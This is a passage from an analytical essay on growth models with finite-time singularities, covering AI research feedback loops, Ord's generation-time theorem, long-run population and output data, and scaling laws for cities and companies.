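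It also gives the number that matters most for AI, the returns ratio r = λ/β. When research effort grows steadily, technology eventually becomes proportional to effort raised to the power r, so each doubling of effort doubles technology r times. For computer chips, Jones puts β at about 0.2, which makes r about 5 if researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1).

### Letting AI supply the labour

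Population growth limits the model because people are the only source of research. Suppose instead that AI can do all of it. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that a unit of computing power yields, and let C be the amount of computing power. The research labour available is then C times A. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the opening equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. The extra λ appears because better software now also means more researchers. The exponent exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r exceeds 1. (In Ord's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions the letter r stands for the exponent itself, although the threshold is still 1.)

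Two cases both have λ at 0.5 and start at a rate that would multiply efficiency by 2.7 in a year if it held steady.

In the first case β is 0.25, so r is 2 and p is 1.25. Doubling the research effort eventually quadruples efficiency, which quadruples the effort, so each increase is larger than the one before. The first three doublings of efficiency take 7.6, 6.4 and 5.4 months. Efficiency reaches 256 times its starting level after three years and, in the equation, becomes infinite after four.

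In the second case β is 1, so r and p are both 0.5. Doubling the effort raises efficiency by only 41 per cent, the next round adds 19 per cent, and the gains keep shrinking. The first three doublings of efficiency take 9.9, 14.1 and 19.9 months. But after three years efficiency has risen more than sixfold, without one extra computer or human researcher. A loop that fails the test for a runaway could therefore matter a good deal to competitors of the company that has it.

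In both cases the machines become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but no more intelligent, so neither is strictly an intelligence explosion. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. The lower bound seems right only if research needs nothing but labour. AI research also needs computers for experiments, and a fixed stock of them can run only so many.

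The model also uses one quantity, A, for both what a system can do and how well it can improve the next system, but one can change without the other. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, notes that a process can keep producing better agents while its own methods of improvement stay the same. In that case the gains don't feed back into the process, and any growth has some other cause.

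### Tasks that machines cannot do

Complete automation is a strong assumption, and some models produce runaway growth without it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones show that income can become infinite at a definite date even when machines do only half of the tasks in producing goods and half of those in producing ideas. (Phil Trammell later found a mistake in the last step of their proof and supplied a correct one. The corrected copy of the paper also points to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.) Jones gives a simpler version, in which growth explodes once the automated share of research tasks reaches β, so if β is two-thirds, automating two-thirds of the tasks is enough.

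He then casts doubt on it by noting that American growth has not sped up, even though computers, lasers and the internet have been automating parts of research for a century. Without them, however, growth might have slowed down.

These results depend on the assumption that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another, without limit. Under this assumption, if machines make a third of all tasks a thousand times more productive, total output rises tenfold. If they make those tasks a million times more productive, output rises a hundredfold, and it has no upper limit as productivity keeps growing.

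Aghion and colleagues think it more natural to assume that the slowest tasks hold back total output, which means an elasticity of substitution below 1. If the elasticity is 1/2, the same thousandfold improvement raises output by just under 50 per cent. An infinite improvement raises it by exactly 50 per cent, because the other two-thirds of the work goes no faster than before. Moving the displaced workers to those tasks raises the maximum to 2.25 times the original output.

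There is a good argument for the weak-link assumption, which holds that the elasticity of substitution between inputs is below 1. If the elasticity were above 1, accumulating ordinary machinery would have produced explosive growth even without AI. If it were exactly 1, two centuries of automation should have permanently raised growth rates. Neither happened in the twentieth-century United States. But this evidence comes from whole economies, and an AI company might be able to replace one input with another more easily than a country can.

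With weak links, a single burst of automation in research raises the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate. Continuous automation produces exponential growth even with a constant number of researchers. If machines take over 5 per cent of the remaining human research tasks each year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer tasks, and each of those tasks gets about 5 per cent more people every year, as if the population were growing. This growth doesn't run away, however close to complete the automation gets.

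Growth becomes explosive again only with full automation, and Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of explosion. If machines perform every task needed to produce goods while technology keeps improving steadily, the growth rate rises forever but stays finite at any given date. If machines perform every task needed to produce ideas, and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, income becomes infinite in finite time.

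Even then, the remaining ideas may be too hard to find, as Thorstad also argues, and natural laws limit how far some essential tasks can improve. Computers have become more than a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but thermodynamics leaves power stations little room to improve, and the essential tasks that improve most slowly hold back economic growth. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones nevertheless thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, with these weak links slowing the acceleration.

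How much weak links limit growth depends on how many of them stay weak. At an elasticity of substitution of 1/2, automating a third of the tasks can raise output to at most 1.5 times its original level, before anyone changes jobs. With 99 per cent of tasks automated, the ceiling is 100 times the original output, which is still finite but wouldn't feel like much of a restraint.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

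Computer scientists had arrived at the idea of finite-time singularities more directly, before economists took up the question of AI. Ray Solomonoff's argument about processor speed, in which successive doublings take 2 years, then 1, then 1/2, is usually presented in a simplified form.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) models growth from the point where machines can match human computer scientists, and treats people and machines as one research community. Each year, the community grows by the amount of computing power that new spending on machines buys. The price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the community. It halves every four years with human researchers alone, and every two years once the machines contribute as much as the people.

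The date of the singularity depends on spending. If one year's budget, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community, the singularity comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

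Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that such results usually show the equations breaking down and that "infinity is a bit high", but that a growth factor of at least 100 in the 11-year case seemed very likely. He worried about the assumption that the price of computing would keep falling exponentially, and admitted that he had only faith in it, based on past performance.

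In Jones's terms, he had set β to zero, so that each doubling needs no more research than the last. Zero is too low, but a β of 0.2 would still produce runaway growth, with an exponent of about 1.8, if research were all that better chips required. The obstacle is everything else they require, such as money and factories.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) tested how far he could weaken the assumptions and still get a singularity. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, as when one engineer halves the calculation a task needs and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed then grows exponentially. If computers add to it instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, growth has an exponent of 2.

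Moravec thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. So he made computer speed depend less and less strongly on knowledge. The singularity still occurred with a far weaker dependence than he expected. It occurred when speed rose with the square of knowledge, but not when speed was proportional to knowledge. He could not yet solve the equations for the cases in between.

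### Between exponential and infinite

Moravec returned to these models in 2003 and found a kind of growth that the exponent p cannot describe. It occurs when A grows at a speed proportional to A log A, where log A is the natural logarithm, which rises by about 0.69 each time A doubles.

The percentage growth rate is then proportional to log A. It rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential, but each doubling of A only adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas an exponent above 1 would make each doubling multiply it. In the logarithmic case, successive doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. That series has no finite total, unlike 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. One-third and one-quarter together exceed a half, as do the next four terms together and then the next eight, so the sum eventually passes any number and A does not reach infinity in finite time.

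Ord turns this into a general test. The time needed to gain a small amount of A is that amount divided by the speed of growth at that level of A. Adding up these times over every level from the start to infinity gives the time from the start to the singularity. If the total is infinite, there is no singularity.

In the table below, every rule starts with A at 1 and a speed of 1. Adding 1 to the logarithm makes the starting speeds equal and doesn't affect the long-run behaviour.

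| Speed of growth | A at time 0.9 | Time to reach a million | Infinite at time |
|---|---|---|---|
| √A | 2.1 | 1,998 | never |
| A | 2.5 | 13.8 | never |
| A^1.01 | 2.5 | 12.9 | 100 |
| A(1 + log A) | 4.3 | 2.7 | never |
| A² | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| A(1 + log A)² | about 8,100 | 0.93 | 1 |

The third and fourth rows show that the presence of a singularity in the formula is a poor guide to how fast things will move for people living through the growth. A^1.01 takes almost five times as long to reach a million as A(1 + log A), even though only A^1.01 has a singularity.

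Kurzweil thought real growth could follow this unusual rule. In a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg summarises, he argued that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value is the number of users times that logarithm. He preferred this form partly because it avoids infinite information, which he found implausible. Ord arrived at the rule independently by imagining AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as their numbers grow. He concedes that it holds only under a narrow range of conditions, since growth could stop following it if ideas get harder to find.

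### Generation times

All these equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but an AI system can't help design its successor until its developers have finished training it. The generation time, which is the time each cycle of feedback takes, may be months or years, and Ord shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If the exponent is 2 but the gain arrives only at the end of each generation, every generation adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five generations, and its doubling time shrinks towards zero. But if each generation takes one unit of time, A is only 2 at time 1, when the smooth version of the same rule has already gone to infinity. A never becomes infinite later either, because by any date only finitely many generations have passed, and each added a finite amount.

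To get to infinity, the generations themselves have to speed up. Ord's theorem gives two conditions, and a singularity occurs if and only if both hold:

- The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. He names this after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can complete infinitely many steps.
- The improvements, added together, have no upper limit.

The proof is short. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many generations can finish by any given date. If improvement has a limit, even infinitely many generations can't pass it. If the sum is finite and improvement has no limit, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date and carry A past every finite level.

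Solomonoff's example meets both required conditions, because the generation times 2, 1, 1/2 and so on add up to 4, and speed keeps doubling. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail the first condition, however much each generation achieves, because their sum grows without limit.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases, and working out the numbers shows how little the theorem has to do with danger. In the first, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each generation multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it has about 620 digits after four generations, which take just over two units of time. In the second, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. There is a singularity just after time 100, but by time 90 A has risen by only about 225.

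The theorem is useful in practice because it points to something people can measure, the generation time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's chips. Developing better methods for the main stage of training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the agent good at research, so he expects the gains to run out quickly unless the rest improves too.

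If the generation time has a minimum, growth accelerates and then settles into a much steeper exponential instead of reaching a singularity. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months. After that, speed doubles every three months, a sixteenfold increase each year.

Ord finds this kind of path plausible for AI. Progress starts at the exponential pace set by human researchers. It becomes super-exponential as machines take over and the loop gets shorter, then settles into a machine-speed exponential once the loop can't shrink any further. Finally, it flattens as the technology nears some ceiling. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

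An AI company runs many overlapping loops, so a single sequence of generations oversimplifies its work. But growth still can't become infinite in finite time if every loop has some minimum length. Ord gets the same result from a continuous model in which improvements take effect after a fixed delay.

Nor does a floor make the process safe, since even a plain tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of progress every year.

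### What the infinity stands for

Some economists have treated an infinite result as proof that a model is wrong. Sandberg describes a 2007 argument in which growth theorists required that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and that it not have started from nothing at a definite date in the past. An exponent above 1 violates the first requirement and an exponent below 1 violates the second, so only an exponent of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both.

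Sandberg replies that a growth model doesn't need to hold for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, and physicists take these to mark where a theory stops applying, without discarding it everywhere else. Sandberg's view seems the better one. It also means that the scarcity of explosive growth in published economic models is weak evidence against such growth, since, as Sandberg notes, modellers have usually chosen equations that exclude it.

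On this reading, the date of a singularity is the latest date by which some factor the model leaves out must change the course of growth. Jones considers the case where there is a best possible idea, and so a maximum level of technology. A model with a singularity then reaches that maximum on a definite date instead of growing to infinity. After that, growth is exponential and comes only from building more machines. How much the world changes on the way to the maximum depends on how high it is, which the growth equation does not determine.

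Sometimes the infinity results only from the choice of measure. Ord's example is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. A system that fails once in 100 tasks is 99 per cent reliable, one that fails once in 10,000 is 99.99 per cent reliable, and one that never fails has an infinite time between failures and a reliability of 100 per cent. The time between failures could therefore reach infinity on a particular date while reliability rose only slightly, to 100 per cent. The system would then make no mistakes on the tested tasks, but it might still be unable to do others that a person finds easy.

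## Long-run records of population and economic output

If growth causes faster growth, the long-run record of population and economic output should show it. Several researchers have fitted growth equations to that record and calculated the date when the equations go to infinity. The best-known date was Friday 13 November 2026, which has passed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used better statistics and arrived at 2047.

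### The doomsday equation

The usual population models assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow an S-curve and level off. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) suggested that people might be different because they can communicate, and so can form coalitions against nature instead of competing with one another. A bigger coalition may be more effective, in which case a larger population would grow faster in percentage terms.

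To test this, the three authors, who worked in the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The curve that fitted best was:

N = 179 billion ÷ τ^0.99

Here N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. Because the power is very close to 1, the growth rate is about 1 divided by the years remaining, which made it 1.5 per cent in 1960. Each doubling takes about half the time left. This is hyperbolic growth, with a growth exponent p of about 2. The curve typically differed from the data by 7 per cent.

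The fit gave a date of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The decimal corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks the whole forecast was tongue-in-cheek and meant to get people to act on population growth (Rocha 2026, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*).

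The paper supports him. It notes that technology has always kept up with population growth, so our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". It then calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold population steady by reducing the average family to slightly more than two children, and predicts that this will be extraordinarily difficult.

### Why the curve failed

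For 1 July 2026 the formula gives about 475 billion people, increasing at a rate of 265 per cent a year. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for that day as 8.3 billion, with growth of 0.83 per cent over the year. If doomsday is set later by the full margin of error, five and a half years, and the rest of the formula is unchanged, the result is still 31 billion.

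But the curve did well for a surprisingly long time. It gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were 4 billion. According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), it outperformed the conventional forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve at the halfway point in 1994.

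*Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the growth rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2 per cent and had dropped below 1 per cent by 2020, when the curve required about 16 per cent. Population had got so far ahead of the curve that the curve did not catch up until the 1990s. Anyone who checked only the total would therefore have kept trusting the model for three decades after growth had stopped accelerating.

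In the feedback loop, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food and goods, and more food and goods supported more children. The last step stopped holding because people who became richer had fewer children. The economist Oded Galor, whose account Roodman follows, argues that better technology increased the demand for educated workers, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Births per woman fell worldwide from about 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2026, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*.

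That is almost exactly the family size proposed in the 1960 paper. The paper mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families as possible methods, but in most of the world parents chose to have smaller families. The United Nations (2024) expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

### Kremer's model and test

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer turned the loop into an economic model, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. It has two parts. First, land is limited, so extra people on the same land produce less each, and population grows until income is back at subsistence level. Population therefore rises only as far as technology allows. Second, every person has some chance of a useful idea that everyone else can copy, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Together these give:

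growth rate of population = s × N^B

Here s is a constant, and B, the scale effect, is the growth exponent p minus 1. Any B above 0 therefore leads to a finite-time singularity. If B is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. He compared the growth rate between each date and the next with the population at the start of that interval. Roodman reports that Kremer found a scale effect of 1.03 in one version and 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, in another that stopped at 1960. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the population totals, because the model has to explain each step from the one before.

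Ending the data at 1960 helped the model fit, since growth began to slow soon afterwards. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens the link between population and growth. The added years are a tiny part of a million-year record, but they have the largest populations, for which the model predicts the fastest growth.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson proposed instead that growth stays exponential for a very long time and then shifts to a much faster exponential. In his account, a small, fast-growing economy starts inside the old one, as farming did among hunters, and nobody notices it in the totals until it is a large part of the whole.

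He used estimates of world output over two million years, mostly by the economic historian Brad De Long. In the version of May 2000, the model he preferred has three modes:

| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC, where the data begin |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The model of three exponential growth modes and the transitions between them had an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. The comparison slightly favours the exponential model because it has many more adjustable parameters than a single hyperbola.

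Farming shortened the doubling time of output about 250-fold, and industry shortened it about 145-fold. If another growth mode brings a similar jump, output will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson thought a transition was likely within the next century if the pattern holds, and suggested that a possible cause was computers replacing most human labour. He did not expect an endless series of modes, because growth that fast would reach physical limits within a few decades.

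The forecast that the next doubling time will be measured in weeks rests on very little evidence. There have been only two transitions between economic modes, and Hanson gets a third by counting the growth of animal brains before humans as a mode. His other model, which adds four exponentials, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent. It has a slower mode between farming and industry, so the jumps between modes are smaller. The next doubling time could then be from under three weeks to four years.

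The preferred model has also overestimated growth so far. In the model, the farming and industrial modes contributed equally in 2020, which implies that output should have been growing by about 5.5 per cent a year. According to Roodman, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7 per cent a year. De Long added about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth after 1800 to allow for better and more varied goods, but this difference in measurement explains less than half of the gap.

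### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman wrote his paper at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020 and posted it as a preprint in May 2026. He returned to a single accelerating trend and added random shocks. Kremer's method treats the error in each period as independent, so it doesn't account for how the effects of an early shock build up in an accelerating process. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, which would also delay everything that depends on the wheel.

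In Roodman's model, the growth rate of world output depends on a scale effect like Kremer's, a constant term for depreciation and a random shock at every moment. His preferred estimate, based on data from 10,000 BC to 2019, puts the scale effect at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by 46 per cent. Output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the simulated futures, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That last figure assumes the model is correct, and the chance that it is wrong is far larger.

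The result holds up fairly well when he changes the data, but the date moves a good deal:

| Data | Scale effect | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BC (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| World output from 1 million BC | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World output from 10,000 BC, stopping at 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
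| De Long's output series, stopping at 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population only, from 10,000 BC | about 0.5 | 2175 |

The fifth row shows a problem with using the model as a forecast. The median date for the singularity was 2031 with data up to 2000, but it moved 16 years later, to 2047, with data up to 2019.

Roodman acknowledges that the model fits some periods badly. If the model were right, actual output would fall randomly above and below the middle of its predictions. Instead, the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are progressively higher within the predicted range, and those since 1960 are progressively lower. The model underestimates output during the industrial revolution and overestimates it in the later decades, when population growth slowed.

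The model does much worse with income per person. When it is fitted to income in France, which Roodman uses to represent the leading economies, the typical simulated history goes to infinity before 6600 BC. A curve fitted to thousands of years of almost no change followed by two centuries of rapid growth puts the take-off at the wrong time. Roodman had warned that a model with one variable suits total output better than a ratio such as income per person, but the failure still matters because income per person is what changed most in the industrial revolution.

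### The ancient data

The strongest criticism of this research concerns its data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book that was already decades old.

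Roodman notes that published population estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but also that their authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate. Estimates of ancient output are less reliable still, because De Long calculated them from the population figures. There are almost no data for the time before farming. Hanson's model relies on an estimate of half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC, but Roodman multiplied the area and density given in the original source and got 9.65 million.

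Small errors matter because the argument depends on comparing growth rates. Suppose population grew 40-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1 and then 2.5-fold by 1500. It doubled every 1,900 years in the first period and every 1,100 in the second, so growth accelerated. If the population in AD 1 was actually one and a half times as large, the doubling times become 1,700 and 2,000 years, so growth slowed. An error of that size is entirely possible for AD 1, because few societies counted their people then.

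Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence that economists had not used, including population estimates from radiocarbon dates. Different regions had bursts of rapid growth at different times, and the most reliable series were, if anything, slight evidence against steady acceleration. He thinks a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution explains the record at least as well as steady acceleration does, which would leave no long trend to extend into the future. He adds that Kremer's model probably exaggerates how much early growth came from innovation, and may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from newer data.

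Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing the wrong number. A growth rate proportional to size means a scale effect of exactly 1, which is what Kremer found. But any scale effect above 0 leads to a singularity if it continues, so rejecting 1 doesn't refute Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. He agreed that acceleration may well have come in episodes, but said this doesn't rule out a singularity, since Hanson's episodes lead to equally extreme predictions.

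He is right about the mathematics, but the reply does not solve the problem with the data. If we can't tell whether growth sped up or slowed down before 1500, we also can't tell whether the scale effect in that period was above 0. Roodman's check, in the second and third rows of the table, raises or lowers all the old figures together. Errors that made the figures too high at one date and too low at the next would distort the results more.

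A detailed comment under Garfinkel's essay makes a better case for continuous acceleration. The commenter accepts that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. The data since 1500 are good, and they show growth rising over several centuries in a way that a sequence of three exponentials fits very poorly. Dropping the earlier figures also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against acceleration, the slow growth over those 1,500 years. This seems persuasive as a reply to Hanson's version, but less so against a gradual one-off transition, in which growth would also rise from 1500 onwards and then level off, as it has since the 1960s.

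### Two centuries of steady growth

The best data come from the richest countries, and they show hardly any acceleration. Income per person in the United States has grown steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7 per cent a year. At that rate, income grows about 29-fold in two hundred years. If income growth had followed Roodman's scale effect of 0.55, that increase would have raised the growth rate from 1.7 to about 11 per cent a year.

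World output accelerated during much of the same period, partly because population was growing faster and partly because more countries were industrialising. A poor country can grow very quickly by adopting existing technology, but it slows down once it has caught up, as Japan did. So the world's growth rate can rise for decades while the leading economies, which have to invent new technology, grow no faster than before.

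Accelerating growth is easier to explain with economic theory than steady growth. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce twice as much. If their technology also improves, they produce more than twice as much and can put the extra into more workers, machines and research, so growth speeds up by itself.

Such a model produces constant growth only if the returns balance exactly. In the standard models, economists avoid this requirement by assuming that at least one input, such as technology or population, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman says the steady growth in the results comes from that assumption.

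Jones answers that population growth provides the steady push. This is sensible in principle, but American population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population while the share of people in research rises, but that share can't rise indefinitely. Roodman concludes that the last two centuries may be a temporary departure from the accelerating trend or the start of a slowdown.

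He can reasonably say that nobody should count on 1.7 per cent growth forever, but economists' difficulty in explaining steady growth is no evidence that it didn't happen. The data for steady growth are good, though it has no theory comparable to the good one behind the hyperbolic reading, whose data are mostly bad. Where theory and data conflict, the data should count for more.

### Families, machines and extrapolation

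All these records describe a feedback loop that depended on people having children. Extra food took a generation to produce extra inventors, and the loop failed when parents decided to have fewer children. The feedback loop in AI development doesn't depend on births, because a company that wants more AI researchers can run more copies. The fact that world population won't reach infinity on 13 November is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, just as staying on the curve would have been weak evidence for one.

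Scott Alexander (2019) argued in *1960* that slower population growth broke the loop, and that AI could repair it by turning money into researchers without population growth. Whether it would depends on the returns ratio r for AI research and on how much experiments and factories slow the work. Neither can be estimated from world output, because that total combines farming, medicine, trade and all other production, and its scale effect may be very different from the one inside an AI laboratory.

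The long-run records also cover only one world history. Separate regions could in principle provide independent tests, but Roodman found that Eurasia dominates the world total throughout and that records for the Americas before 1500 are too short and uncertain to use.

The equations also allow more than one outcome. Roodman simulated an economy twice, with starting stocks of technology, capital and skills that differed by about 0.3 per cent. One economy sank into permanent poverty and the other took off around 1800. When he then let economic activity use up natural resources, the economy that had taken off collapsed, and its output fell to zero. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could accelerate sharply, most plausibly through AI, or decline.

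## Measured growth and decline of cities, companies and states

Researchers can test whether being bigger helps an organisation grow by comparing thousands of cities, tens of thousands of listed companies and a long record of states, whereas the world economy has only one history. An organisation has increasing returns if doubling its size more than doubles what it produces, and reinvestment can then make its growth accelerate. Large cities may have increasing returns, but large companies on average do not, and large states have repeatedly broken up.

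### What a city gains by doubling

The best-known measurements come from Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*. They collected figures on wages, patents, crime, roads and much else, mostly for American cities but also for cities in Europe and China, and fitted them to a simple formula:

Y = Y₀N^β

Here Y is the quantity, N is the city's population, Y₀ is a constant and β is the scaling exponent. If β is 1, cities of all sizes have the same amount per person. If it is above 1, bigger cities have more per person.

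| Quantity | Exponent β | Amount per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Private research jobs, US | 1.34 | 27% more |
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 21% more |
| New AIDS cases, US | 1.23 | 17% more |
| Serious crimes, US | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Homes, US | 1.00 | no change |
| Electrical cable, Germany | 0.87 | 9% less |
| Petrol stations, US | 0.77 | 15% fewer |

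Infrastructure has exponents of around 0.8, because people in a big city share it. Things that depend on contact between people, including wages, inventions, crime and disease, have exponents above 1. People also walk about 23 per cent faster in a city ten times as large. By contrast, hearts beat more slowly in larger animal species.

### The singularity in the city equation

Bettencourt and colleagues then turned these comparisons into a theory of growth. A city has an income of Y₀N^β. It spends R a year to support each resident, and whatever is left over pays for new residents at a cost of E each:

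dN/dt = (Y₀N^β − RN) ÷ E

If β is below 1, upkeep eventually uses up all the income and the city levels off at a fixed size, much as an animal does. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if β is above 1, it ends in a finite-time singularity. In these last two cases the equation behaves like the usual one for self-reinforcing growth, with β as the growth exponent p.

No city can reach that point, because its resources run out first. The same equation then predicts stagnation and collapse. Once income falls below upkeep, the city shrinks and loses income faster than it loses people. To escape this decline, it needs an innovation large enough to restart the process with new values of Y₀, R and E.

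By the paper's estimate, a city of a million people has about 50 years before its singularity, so the innovation has to arrive before then. Larger cities have less time. With β at 1.15, the time available falls by 10 per cent whenever the population doubles. If the population doubles between each innovation and the next, each interval is 10 per cent shorter than the last, and infinitely many of them would fit into about ten times the length of the first. Innovation therefore only postpones the singularity, which is the basis for the paper's conclusion that innovations must come ever faster.

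Their main evidence that real cities behave like this is New York, which went through successively shorter bursts of super-exponential growth with slowdowns in between. But New York is only one city, and its growth is irregular enough that an analyst has some freedom to choose where each burst begins.

The equation also assumes that the resources needed to support a resident (R) or add one (E) stay constant. Yet the paper reports that housing costs rise with city size about as fast as wealth does. If both R and E rose in step with income per person, growth would be only exponential, however high the wages. Cities also grow largely by attracting people from elsewhere, so they can't all keep growing this way when the world's population is growing more slowly.

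### Where the city ends

Later researchers have questioned the exponents. A city has no obvious edge, and counting only the built-up area gives different totals from including every town that sends commuters. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) tested many possible city boundaries in England and Wales and found that most quantities rose in proportion to population whichever boundary was used. *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015) found that exponents could change class depending on whether a city was defined by its buildings or by how people use the area.

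This matters because many of the exponents are close to 1. Doubling a city's population raises income per person by 3.5 per cent if β is 1.05 and lowers it by 3.4 per cent if β is 0.95. Those cities are similar by ordinary standards, but the growth equation gives the first a singularity and the second a maximum size. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) calls it a serious problem that the choice of definition can decide which side of 1 a quantity falls on. Even *How the geometry of cities explains urban scaling laws* (2019), which defends the laws as holding for almost all cities, accepts that this can happen. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the exponents also depend on the statistical method, and that the formula treats each city as isolated from the others.

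Another difficulty with the method is that the exponents come from comparing different cities at one date, while the growth equation describes one city over time. *Scaling trajectories of cities* found that in Sweden, a doubling of population was associated with wages 3.9 per cent higher when comparing cities, and 9.4 per cent higher within a city over time. The within-city result supports increasing returns, although the pattern was not reliable in places with fewer than 75,000 people. However, the exponent from the comparison between cities would have given the wrong growth path.

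Big cities probably make their residents somewhat more productive, but nobody has shown that this causes runaway population growth. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* describes research finding that, over the past 5,000 years, one city would occasionally become far larger than any before it. Other cities then caught up but did not grow much beyond its size, as if city size had a ceiling until conditions changed.

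### Companies earn less per dollar as they grow

Bettencourt and colleagues thought their conclusions would very likely extend to corporations. Geoffrey West, one of the five authors, later helped test this prediction, which turned out to be wrong. Zhang, Kempes and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies*, used the accounts of 31,553 companies on American markets between 1950 and 2018, and 3,160 on Chinese markets between 1996 and 2020. They measured a company's size by its assets, everything of value it owns.

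Sales and profits both rose more slowly than assets. For profits the exponent was about 0.85 in America and 0.83 in China. At the American exponent, if a company earns 10 per cent a year on its assets, a typical company ten times as large earns about 7 per cent, and one a thousand times as large earns about 3.5 per cent.

A company can grow by keeping its profits or by borrowing. American companies of all sizes borrow about the same share of their assets, roughly half on average, so borrowing speeds growth up without changing its shape. Growth then follows the profits, with a growth exponent p of 0.85, which is slower than exponential. The theory predicts that assets rise roughly as the sixth power of time, and the data agree. On this curve, a company takes about an eighth of its age to double in size. At age 10 that is 15 months, and at age 50 it is more than six years. (Age here means the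 time the curve would have needed to reach the company's present size, which may differ from the date on its letterhead.)

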